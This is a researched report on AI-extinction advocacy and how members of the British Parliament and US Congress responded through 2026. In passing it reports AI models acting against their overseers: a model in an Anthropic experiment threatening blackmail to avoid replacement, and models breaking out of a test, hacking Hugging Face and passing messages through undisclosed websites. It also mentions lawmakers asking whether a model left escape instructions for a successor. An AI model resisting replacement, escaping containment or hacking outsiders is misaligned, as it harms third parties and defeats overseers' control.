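A count of meetings measures effort and access. It shows that offices were willing to hear about the subject, which was useful to know in 2023, when many people in the field had never tried to brief one. It is a poor measure of influence, partly because each group counts something different. CAIP counted meetings, so several could have been with the same friendly staffer. ControlAI's American total of 18 is a number of people, and its total of 90 is a number of offices.

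Staffers are also polite. Orpheus noted that none would ever tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. For the same reason, García Martínez ignores compliments and watches instead whether people sign, make introductions or offer to host an event.

A lawmaker's signature is better evidence of support than a friendly meeting, but a lawmaker can sign something and forget it. ControlAI therefore also counts public speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it has already briefed mentions extinction or preventing superintelligence. It had recorded 21 of these in Britain by spring 2026. Requiring those topics keeps its staff from drifting toward easier subjects. Some lawmakers may have agreed to a briefing because they were already worried, so the count does not prove that the briefings led them to speak out.

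The most convincing evidence would be a change in a bill that an outsider could trace to a meeting. In Britain, ControlAI helped a supportive member of Parliament draft an amendment, proposed in March 2026, that would let ministers order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven other members backed it, but Parliament had not yet considered it when lgonza and a co-author published their comparison. CAIP's three edits might be equally good evidence, but outsiders can't see them.

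### Does talk of extinction lose the room?

The originator of ControlAI's plan argues that the AI safety movement avoided its own message for a decade. He says that before the British campaign, experts warned him that he could not talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence and should stick to current issues. Over a hundred lawmakers then signed a statement that mentioned both. He thinks advocates kept inventing sophisticated reasons not to tell people the plain truth. In his view, nobody wants to die, so most lawmakers need information more than persuasion.

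CAIP seems to have found the opposite. Green-Lowe reported that when its staff raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting." When they proposed mandatory audits, congressional staffers were interested, invited them back and introduced them to more senior colleagues.

However, CAIP was reporting a reaction to a policy. It spoke openly about catastrophic risk, and congressional staffers lost interest when it suggested stopping the research. ControlAI's British statement mentioned the danger but asked only for regulation. The two experiences are compatible because legislators may be willing to hear that AI could cause extinction and still end the conversation when someone asks them to ban it. ControlAI's American briefings are a better test because they do ask for a ban, but ControlAI has not published how many members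 agreed.

Research on public opinion gives more reason for caution about leading with extinction. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab published a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults that measured how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. The index seems to be relative, so the score does not mean that only 14 percent of people would act. The trial was preregistered, and it measured more than stated opinions, since more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

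A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years, a period when warnings about extinction became more common. The warnings did not necessarily cause the fall, since people may simply have got used to chatbots.

A technology entrepreneur who collected these findings in 2026 argued that extinction is the wrong message for mobilizing the public, and that campaigners should start with harms people can see, such as data centers or chatbots that befriend children. But he praised ControlAI for using extinction to persuade members of Parliament. Campaigners have to motivate a citizen to sign a petition or attend a meeting, whereas a lawmaker in a briefing is already in the room for 45 minutes. The trial is therefore strong evidence about advertising but much weaker evidence about briefings.

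In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate problems. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms. But members of Congress have far less time than survey participants, so talk of extinction may still displace present-day harms from a crowded committee agenda.

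ControlAI's critics mostly question how much its signatures mean. When it had 112, one critic counted 35 members of the House of Commons among them, out of 650. He looked up five of the 35 and found that only one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. That February, 33 members had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, especially to children. Five is a tiny sample, but the comparison with the motion is fair. A list of this size may show only that some members of Parliament are uneasy about AI in general. Another critic suspected that information was enough to get lawmakers to sign, but that they would need much more persuading to pass a law that cost companies a lot of money. Orpheus had seen something similar in 2023, when staffers accepted the danger and left the work to others.

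Gentler messages have their own risk. Years after ControlAI's deepfake campaign, a critic accused ControlAI of exaggerating the problem to slow AI down. ControlAI insisted that it had been sincere, and it did support laws against deepfakes. But an advocate who fears extinction and talks only about something else invites this suspicion, and a staffer who later discovers the real motive may not agree to another meeting. García Martínez gives every party the same message for this reason.

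The most serious objection is that the warning might lead politicians to decide that their own country must have such a powerful technology first. Some of the people who heard early that AI could be dangerous, including Elon Musk, responded by founding companies to build it. ControlAI answers that superintelligence nobody can control would give its owner no power, and that democracies spread decisions among many people, which should make them more cautious than a lone entrepreneur.

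That answer works only if lawmakers understand the part about control. Orpheus observed that Washington usually responds to a dangerous new technology by trying to develop it before its rivals do, and that this would not work for AI mainly because of misalignment. An advocate who speaks only of "global security risks" could therefore make a staffer more eager to develop AI first.

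## How many members of Congress take the risk seriously?

On June 25, 2025, a House committee that studies competition with China held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead." Members spent most of it on chips, electricity and China, but several asked what would happen if people lost control of the AI that both countries were racing to build, and some observers saw a breakthrough. This mix of concerns also made later attempts to count the worried members difficult, because a member who sounds alarmed about AI may be worried mainly about who builds it first.

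### The hearing of June 2025

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. He told his colleagues that it showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control," according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans.

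The forecaster Peter Wildeford took the clip as a literal warning about a machine uprising. But right after showing it, Krishnamoorthi said China was trying to dominate AGI, which would "seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn." By then he seemed to be describing a tool of the Chinese government, not a machine that no one controlled.

One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that the United States was in two races. The first was with China for economic and military advantage. The second was to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test AI systems for this danger, and suggested narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. His argument let members bring up superintelligence while staying on the committee's subject.

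Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members." This became one of the most quoted lines of the hearing, but Johnson went on to say that America had "got to win." Beall had warned of a crisis if any nation, particularly a hostile one, developed superintelligence, but Johnson recalled this as a warning about what would happen "if we lose this race." He then asked where to put data centers and whether too much attention to safety would slow the country down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he saw no such tradeoff so far, while Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, said too much attention to safety would "absolutely" slow the country down.

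Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the most direct question about loss of control. She wanted to know whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country, "including our own," might accidentally create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who later co-sponsored the kill switch bill, said AI systems would soon do their own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control." Clark replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. He was referring to an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model, playing an assistant at a fictional firm, threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had asked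 about the same experiment. Clark told him not to worry, because companies were studying such behavior and publishing the results, but Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

Fourteen members spoke at the hearing. Only Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Moran clearly raised the possibility of AI acting against its makers' wishes or outside human control. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, expected the first country to build superintelligence to become the superpower of the century, and wanted the United States to pursue AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Other members asked about smuggled chips, jobs, the power supply and the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

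*Washington is waking up to AGI*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, described a level of awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago." Its writer compared the mood to spring 2023 and thought it would last longer this time, but admitted this might be wishful thinking. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was less impressed and still saw "way too much obsession with 'beat China'," though he said the hearing was progress.

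### What had officials been reading?

Two months before the hearing, a nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027," a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research while the United States and China race each other, and people may lose control of the resulting AI. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In public, he treated a pause in AI development as at least conceivable if AI began to escape human control, but worried that pausing would hurt America in its race with China. Advocates of a pause disagreed about whether his position was encouraging.

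Vance is the clearest case of "AI 2027" reaching a senior official. Nobody mentioned the scenario at the June hearing. Moran asked about automated research, which the scenario also describes, but he could have heard about that from a staffer, an advocate or Anthropic, so his question is poor evidence that he had read it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, came out in September 2025, too late to have prompted the hearing. But the office of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, cites the book in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a description of his bill. The office says that the book's title summarizes the risk and that Soares was consulted on the bill. The bill would fund research at NIST and elsewhere on how to detect and prevent AI systems that develop their own goals, try to preserve themselves or copy themselves.

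Sherman asks for much less than the book's authors want. He considers a pause in AI research unlikely and wants to start by spending "a few million" dollars on defense against AI. He also worries a great deal about AI becoming self-aware, though the usual argument for loss of control doesn't depend on self-awareness. The bill shows that the book's argument reached one office and that Soares, one of its authors, helped with the legislation. But Sherman may have consulted Soares because he was already worried, so the bill doesn't show that the book changed his mind.

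The book's website has a page of encouraging statements by politicians, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, which includes Tokuda's question from the hearing. Tokuda told Beall that his testimony "makes clear" that superintelligence is one of the largest existential threats. The website's quotation starts after those words, so her summary of a witness's view looks like her own declaration. She seemed to agree with Beall, so the cut doesn't reverse her meaning, but anyone who counts worried politicians from lists like this will get too high a number.

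### Asking two AI models to read Congress

The most systematic count is *What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026), published on January 16 on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. The pseudonymous author spent a few hundred dollars on the project, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every current member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

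Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. About 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously, or to be "AGI-pilled," as zroe1 put it. The published list of 21 includes ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent.

A member can take AGI seriously without fearing it, so zroe1 added a short note about each member's attitude to safety. The 21 members split much less evenly when sorted by those notes.

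| Attitude in zroe1's notes | Members | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about safety, fully or mostly | Beyer, Blumenthal, Foster, Hawley, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu, Moran, Sanders, Sherman, Tokuda, Wasserman Schultz | 8 Democrats, 2 Republicans, 1 independent |
| Somewhat or perhaps concerned | Crenshaw, Murphy, Rounds | 1 Democrat, 2 Republicans |
| Focused mainly on winning the AI race | Burlison, Crawford, Guthrie, Mace, Ricketts, Slotkin, Westerman | 1 Democrat, 6 Republicans |

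By this count, about 11 members, roughly 2 percent of Congress, had shown clear concern about AI safety by January 2026. The number worried about extinction may be lower, because the evidence is much stronger for some members than for others. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat, spoke of "the end of humanity" and said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance was worth worrying about. Josh Hawley's quote on the list, "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist," could express a cultural objection to AI as easily as a fear of losing control of it.

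Some of the others are on the list for even weaker reasons. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, said AI would probably be one of the most consequential technologies of the century, which many people who dismiss AGI would also accept. Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, recorded a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2023. zroe1 published a longer file of quotes for every member, so the case for some of them may be stronger than it looks. Sanders, for example, said in summer 2025 that knowledgeable people feared AI might come to control humanity, which is stronger than the quote zroe1 chose for him.

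The count also overlaps with the June hearing. The quotes zroe1 chose for Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda both come from that hearing, and zroe1 noted that Tokuda had said very little about the subject elsewhere. She might not have been on the list if the committee had met a year later. The hearing and the count are therefore not independent signs of concern in Congress.

### How reliable are the scores?

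GPT-4o scored the members on numerical scales. On the China scale, 0 meant a member did not mention China or thought it irrelevant to AI, 50 meant China was one motive among several, and 100 meant it was the only one. For existential risk, GPT-4o was told to judge whether the member thought AI was a danger to humanity, "not just the US," which was meant to keep fear of China out of the score.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. If GPT-4o gave scores of 90 and 30 equal probability for a member, zroe1 recorded the average, 60. Averaging makes the scores steadier, but it can't correct a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently. It can also hide ambiguity, since 60 might mean that a member is moderately worried or that GPT-4o couldn't determine whether the member is worried at all.

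The author, zroe1, called the scores noisy but checked some of them and found them reasonable. The quotes in the article are more reliable, because zroe1 checked each one against its source. The 151 members without quotes are harder to assess, because they may have said nothing, or Claude may have missed a local interview or a remark deep in a hearing transcript. Both models are now old, and zroe1 estimated that a rerun would cost about $300, so somebody could produce a better count cheaply.

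Democrats in Congress were not clearly more worried about existential risk than Republicans. The plot of members' concern against their ideology looked "mostly like noise" to zroe1, except that most of the members with the highest concern scores were Democrats. But the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to talk about AI only in terms of China.

The plot also seemed to show that moderates worried less than members at either extreme. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* pointed out that this could be an illusion. Congress has few moderates and few members who worry about existential risk, so hardly any moderates would appear near the top of the plot even if ideology made no difference. The author agreed that this was possible.

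Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed recurring themes in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Leach found that the participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and examined how they shaped the stories told about AI. The study helps explain where members get their ideas, but it doesn't measure how many of them are worried.

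Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members use words like "superintelligence" in the Congressional Record, the official account of what they say on the floor. Such a count would leave out the June hearing, because committees publish their transcripts separately. It would also include Torres's call to win the race to superintelligence without distinguishing it from a warning against building it.

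### Scoring Nathaniel Moran

A member's score can depend heavily on which sentences the scorer reads. For example, a note in *What Washington Says About AGI* describes Moran as concerned about safety but "still very focused on US-China relations," and his remarks at the June hearing could support either half of that description.

He began with China, thanking the witnesses for informing the public about the threat from the Chinese Communist Party "if we do not win this AI race" and saying American innovators would win if the government got out of their way. Later he asked how the United States could make the best use of automated AI research while keeping China from doing the same, and what "red line" America could not allow China to cross. Judged on these passages alone, he would rank near the top of the China scale and near the bottom for existential risk.

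But the capability Moran wanted to deny China was AI that improves itself in ways people can't control. Beall answered that the danger starts when an AI system can build its own successors, and he did not limit this to Chinese systems. Moran said he "absolutely" agreed, then repeated that America had to win. A scorer who saw only Moran's question about control and his agreement with Beall could reasonably put him among the members most worried about losing control.

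Moran's later statements make the second reading more plausible. In the quote zroe1 chose, he calls for investment in overseeing automated AI research, including ways to understand and control AI systems. In July 2026 he and Ted Lieu introduced their kill switch bill, which would also let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down. In Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Moran said that stewardship requires people to stay able "to control the technology we build." He did not mention China in that statement, though he also said AI should keep advancing.

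None of these remarks mentions human extinction. Moran probably takes loss of control seriously and also wants America to win. He may think the two aims are compatible, as Clark told Johnson they were. Someone who holds both views is hard to place on a scale that treats China as a rival explanation for a member's concern.

### Letters and statements in 2026

More members spoke up in 2026, as AI companies disclosed what their models could do. On April 16, soon after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction," according to SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*. Robert Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, told the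 members that he did not think AI would kill everyone, but that he wanted the government to fund serious safety research.

zroe1's list included Burlison but not Crane. At the roundtable, Burlison praised the industry, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*, and asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI firms. Other members worried about pornographic images, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use.

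On May 13, 35 House members, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to the national cyber director about AI systems that find security flaws in software (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). The signers included Randy Weber and Marc Veasey, who had both asked about AI at the 2018 hearing with Greg Brockman, and five people on zroe1's list: Beyer, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu and Moran. They asked for a plan to handle the flood of newly found flaws and for a way to notice when AI suddenly became more capable, including at developing its own successors. They also warned that China would try to steal advanced models, but did not mention extinction.

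The tone sharpened after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. On August 3, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later, 19 Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Speaker Mike Johnson to make the heads of the largest AI companies testify under oath. In their letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and warned of a much larger catastrophe. They also warned that AI could put millions of people out of work.

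Casar also helped lead a letter to OpenAI with 29 signers, and a letter to Anthropic had 22, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. Adding up all these signatures would count some members more than once. Only Ro Khanna of California signed both the May letter and the letter to Speaker Johnson, so those two letters represent 53 different House members. That is several times the number zroe1 found to be clearly concerned about safety, but a member can want answers about a hacking incident without expecting AI to threaten humanity.

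None of the 19 members who wrote to the speaker was on zroe1's list. This suggests the July incident brought in members who had not been among the most outspoken on AGI, though some may have worried about it privately. It also fits Lieu's complaint in 2024 that lawmakers needed a definite harm to legislate against.

### Do they vote the way they talk?

All these counts rely on what members say or sign. A reader of zroe1's article who had recently started working in politics warned that a member can express concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it. Legislation is complicated, so the member can always cite some flaw as the reason. The reader added that some of the politicians who explain an issue best are also the most influenced by special interests.

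zroe1's method can also undercount concern, because it would miss a member who fears extinction but talks publicly about Chinese theft or software flaws to attract more co-sponsors. Comparing members' statements with their votes would help with both errors, but Congress has held very few votes that could settle the matter.

Sponsoring a bill is somewhat better evidence that a member takes the risk seriously than a remark at a hearing, because the sponsor has to defend a particular proposal. Sherman's research bill and the kill switch bill both deal directly with AI that people can't control. The kill switch bill would be the more useful test if it reached the floor on its own. It would impose duties on powerful companies, so a member who voted for it would be doing so despite their objections.

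## What set off the alarm in Congress in September 2026?

On September 8, 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote on X that people in the industry believed AI could kill everyone within a few years. By the end of that week, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. The post set off the alarm, but members had been reacting for more than a month to news that AI models had broken into other organizations' computers, and a few had been worried for longer.

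### From February to August

Bernie Sanders was one of the few. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a floor speech on February 25, he warned the Senate that superintelligent AI might escape human control and threaten the human race (Sanders, 2026). He said Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, had told him there was a real chance of this. He said nobody should want to win a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet." But he spent much more of the speech on jobs, billionaires, children and electricity, and the remedy he announced, a halt to new data centers, could have been a response to any of these.

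In the spring Sanders held a panel with American and Chinese scientists, including the dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. An automated summary, Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), reports that the panelists were less worried about chatbots than about AI agents that work on their own for long periods. Sanders asked whether people were exaggerating the existential risk. According to Citizen Portal, David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the situation an "acute crisis" because researchers have no reliable way to align such agents with human goals.

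Concern about hacking brought more members to the subject. The House letter to the national cyber director in May followed Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos model. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress was already arguing about regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), published two days before the order, describes a split between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules.

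In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, then signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic soon reported incidents of its own. On August 10, Casar and colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings, complaining that Anthropic's models had hacked outsiders three times and that the company had taken months to notice.

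House Democrats also sent OpenAI 23 questions, due on August 24. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). So some members were asking about loss of control as well as hacking a month before Coxon resigned. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026) said the government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge," though its signers were also unhappy about how the Commerce Department had handled Anthropic.

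### Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic. He worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. In his post, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He added that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he heard the same people express fear in private.

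Coxon thought the companies' safety research was inadequate given the pressure to move fast, though he did not call it fake, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

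Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that senior employees were generally the most worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate."

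Coxon was describing what could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate ran to about 2036. Hubinger thought the risk from existing models was low, according to NDTV. He feared superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. A member of Congress who read only the headlines could easily have missed the distinction.

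Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but still thought members of Congress needed to hear them, because insiders see models that the public does not. Critics again suspected the companies of exaggerating for commercial gain. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That makes a financial motive unlikely in his case, but it doesn't show that his forecast is right.

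### What members of Congress asked for

Senator Ted Cruz, who had brought up Skynet at his 2016 hearing, called the risk "scary as hell." Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported on September 11 that dozens of members had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans.

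They disagreed on what to do. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, and Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill he co-sponsored with Nathaniel Moran. Ro Khanna proposed that the government certify new models and that companies face criminal penalties. Moran was more cautious than Lieu. "We need AI to flourish," he wrote, and he asked for deliberate and prudent policymaking.

The proposal with the best prospects that year came from Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. Cruz said the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." That description suggests a bill mainly about weapons, whereas Coxon had warned about systems that nobody can control. LaCasse, writing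 for a privacy professionals' association, later cited Gold in reporting that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill, but Gold had described it as already in the works.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Senate leaders to create a select committee on AI at the start of the next Congress. A select committee is a panel set up for one subject, like the House committee on China that held the 2025 hearing. Gallego wanted members of both parties to lead the committee, which could subpoena witnesses and would recommend legislation. Lieu had privately suggested something similar to House Democratic leaders. According to Solender, the idea had wide support, but some members disliked it because a new panel might take subjects away from their own committees.

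*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from Sen. Ruben Gallego's office, cites Coxon and Hubinger as the reason for the request, but the work Gallego wanted the committee to do barely touches on extinction. He listed national security, jobs, children, privacy, elections and the energy supply, along with keeping America's lead. He argued that Congress could act without settling what experts disagree about, including "timelines or probabilities." A senator who thought Coxon was wrong could therefore support the committee without contradiction.

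Sanders kept closer to the original warning. He invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16 about the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity," according to an advance report by Curi (2026), *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The speakers were to be Hinton, Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* notes that the speakers included no one from an AI company, unlike those at Schumer's 2023 forums.

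The same day, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Ten members who work on AI sent House leaders a separate letter requesting an urgent response to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur." Three of the ten were Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, who had played down such dangers in 2024.

### Who was not alarmed

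Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave little sign of treating AI as an emergency. When Coxon resigned, the House had four working days left before the November election. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers and indicated on September 16 that the recess would go ahead. House Democratic leaders held a press event the next day as members left town.

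The Senate had no more planned. Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, pointed out that the committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was giving priority to a bill on college sports, according to Common Dreams. Cruz chairs that committee and could have scheduled a hearing himself, so its schedule is a better guide to his priorities that week than the phrase "scary as hell."

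Some Democrats doubted the warning too. The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke anonymously, told Solender, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who came with extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee because it would save staff from spending time learning about AI. Orpheus had met the same attitude among staffers in 2023.

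Other Democrats wanted action but talked about taking it in 2027, if they won a majority. Representative Joe Morelle of New York called AI an "enormous issue" and, in the same statement, said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing. Fear of AI is hard to separate from campaigning in remarks like this, made eight weeks before an election, but they do show that members expected voters to care.

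### Why did this warning spread when others had not?

Coxon's argument was not new, but the post making it passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings by departing or current insiders since 2023. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, which said "the world is in peril," reached about a million people in two days.

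One explanation is that Coxon's colleagues backed him up. The computer scientist Cal Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation, as he wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The timing fits, since Hubinger replied within a day, while the post was still spreading. But in July far more senior people had signed the letter about pacing AI, without the same effect. If the endorsements mattered, it was probably because of their wording. The July signers asked for policy tools, while Hubinger wrote about killing all humans and gave a number. He also worked for the company Coxon was criticizing, and Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had mostly escaped such rebukes until then.

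The shares Coxon gave up are a weaker explanation. He described them in an interview on September 9, and according to the article about it, his post already had more than 115 million views. The news came too late to explain why so many people had heard his warning, though it may have persuaded some who had.

Public anger about data centers had also made AI a political problem. Lichtenberg reports that several pollsters saw opinion turn against data centers in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of Americans in one survey disapproved of building them rapidly, and 77 percent worried about their electricity rates. This shift may help explain why Sharma's warning, which came just as opinion was turning, did less well than Coxon's. It does not explain why the July letter failed to catch on, because the backlash was already strong by then. People who worry about their electricity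 rates also do not necessarily fear extinction, and Johnson's data center bill addressed only the worry about rates.

The hacking incidents fit the timing of Congress's response better. Members demanded hearings and sent questions to OpenAI in August, before anyone in Congress had reason to know who Coxon was. The press release about the ten members' letter, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), gives the attack on Hugging Face as the first cause and the insiders' warnings as the second. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, also described the break-in when he spoke on September 17. New disclosures kept the incidents in the news. In the week Coxon resigned, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had passed messages through at least ten more websites that the company had not disclosed.

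The incidents alone cannot explain the jump in September, though. Nineteen House Democrats signed the August letter to Johnson, and 107 signed the one in September. Some of that growth was ordinary politics, since Congress was back from its summer break and party leaders backed the demand. But Gallego's request and Sanders's invitation both cited Coxon, and neither was simply a campaign message about the recess. The break-ins were the definite harm that Lieu had found missing in 2024, and Coxon and his colleagues then told members in plain language that it might be the start of something much worse. OpenAI's leaders had prepared members for that message days earlier by warning that AI was entering a frightening phase.

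Chance probably affected the size of the reaction. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who described "availability cascades," in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can start from something as trivial as which accounts share a post first. Nobody can use dates to test this explanation, because a cascade could have begun in any month. But a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, which is a good reason not to treat 100 million views as evidence about AI.

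### Did the attention last?

The alarm lasted through the autumn, but legislation stalled almost at once. Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on September 23 (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders had also appeared that month at a "pro-human" conference in Washington alongside the Trump ally Steve Bannon (CBS News, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk*). The Senate bill that insiders had expected within a week did not appear.

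By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that there would be no committee action before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," Cruz said. Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the arrival of the new Congress. That was discouraging, because Schumer had hoped to pass AI legislation in the 2024 lame-duck session and made no progress. That December, Axios (2024) reported that the mood in Congress had gone from urgent to hands-off.

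Cruz and Klobuchar were talking about their own bill, so their statement does not rule out hearings on AI elsewhere in Congress that autumn. Oversight by letter continued. In early October, Democrats were still pressing the White House about an AI framework it had kept secret (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

By late October lawmakers had also grown impatient with the executives who issued warnings. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that even officials and lawmakers who favor AI wished AI founders would stop talking and build safe products. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans." Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, complained to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about his "panic-inducing commentary."

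Khanna distrusted the executives for almost the opposite reason from Moreno, who wanted less alarming talk. Khanna objected that people like Sam Altman wanted the public to accept some harm in exchange for AI's benefits, and he wanted to take away companies' power to decide how much danger was acceptable. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, saw a chance to attack Trump's friendliness with technology billionaires.

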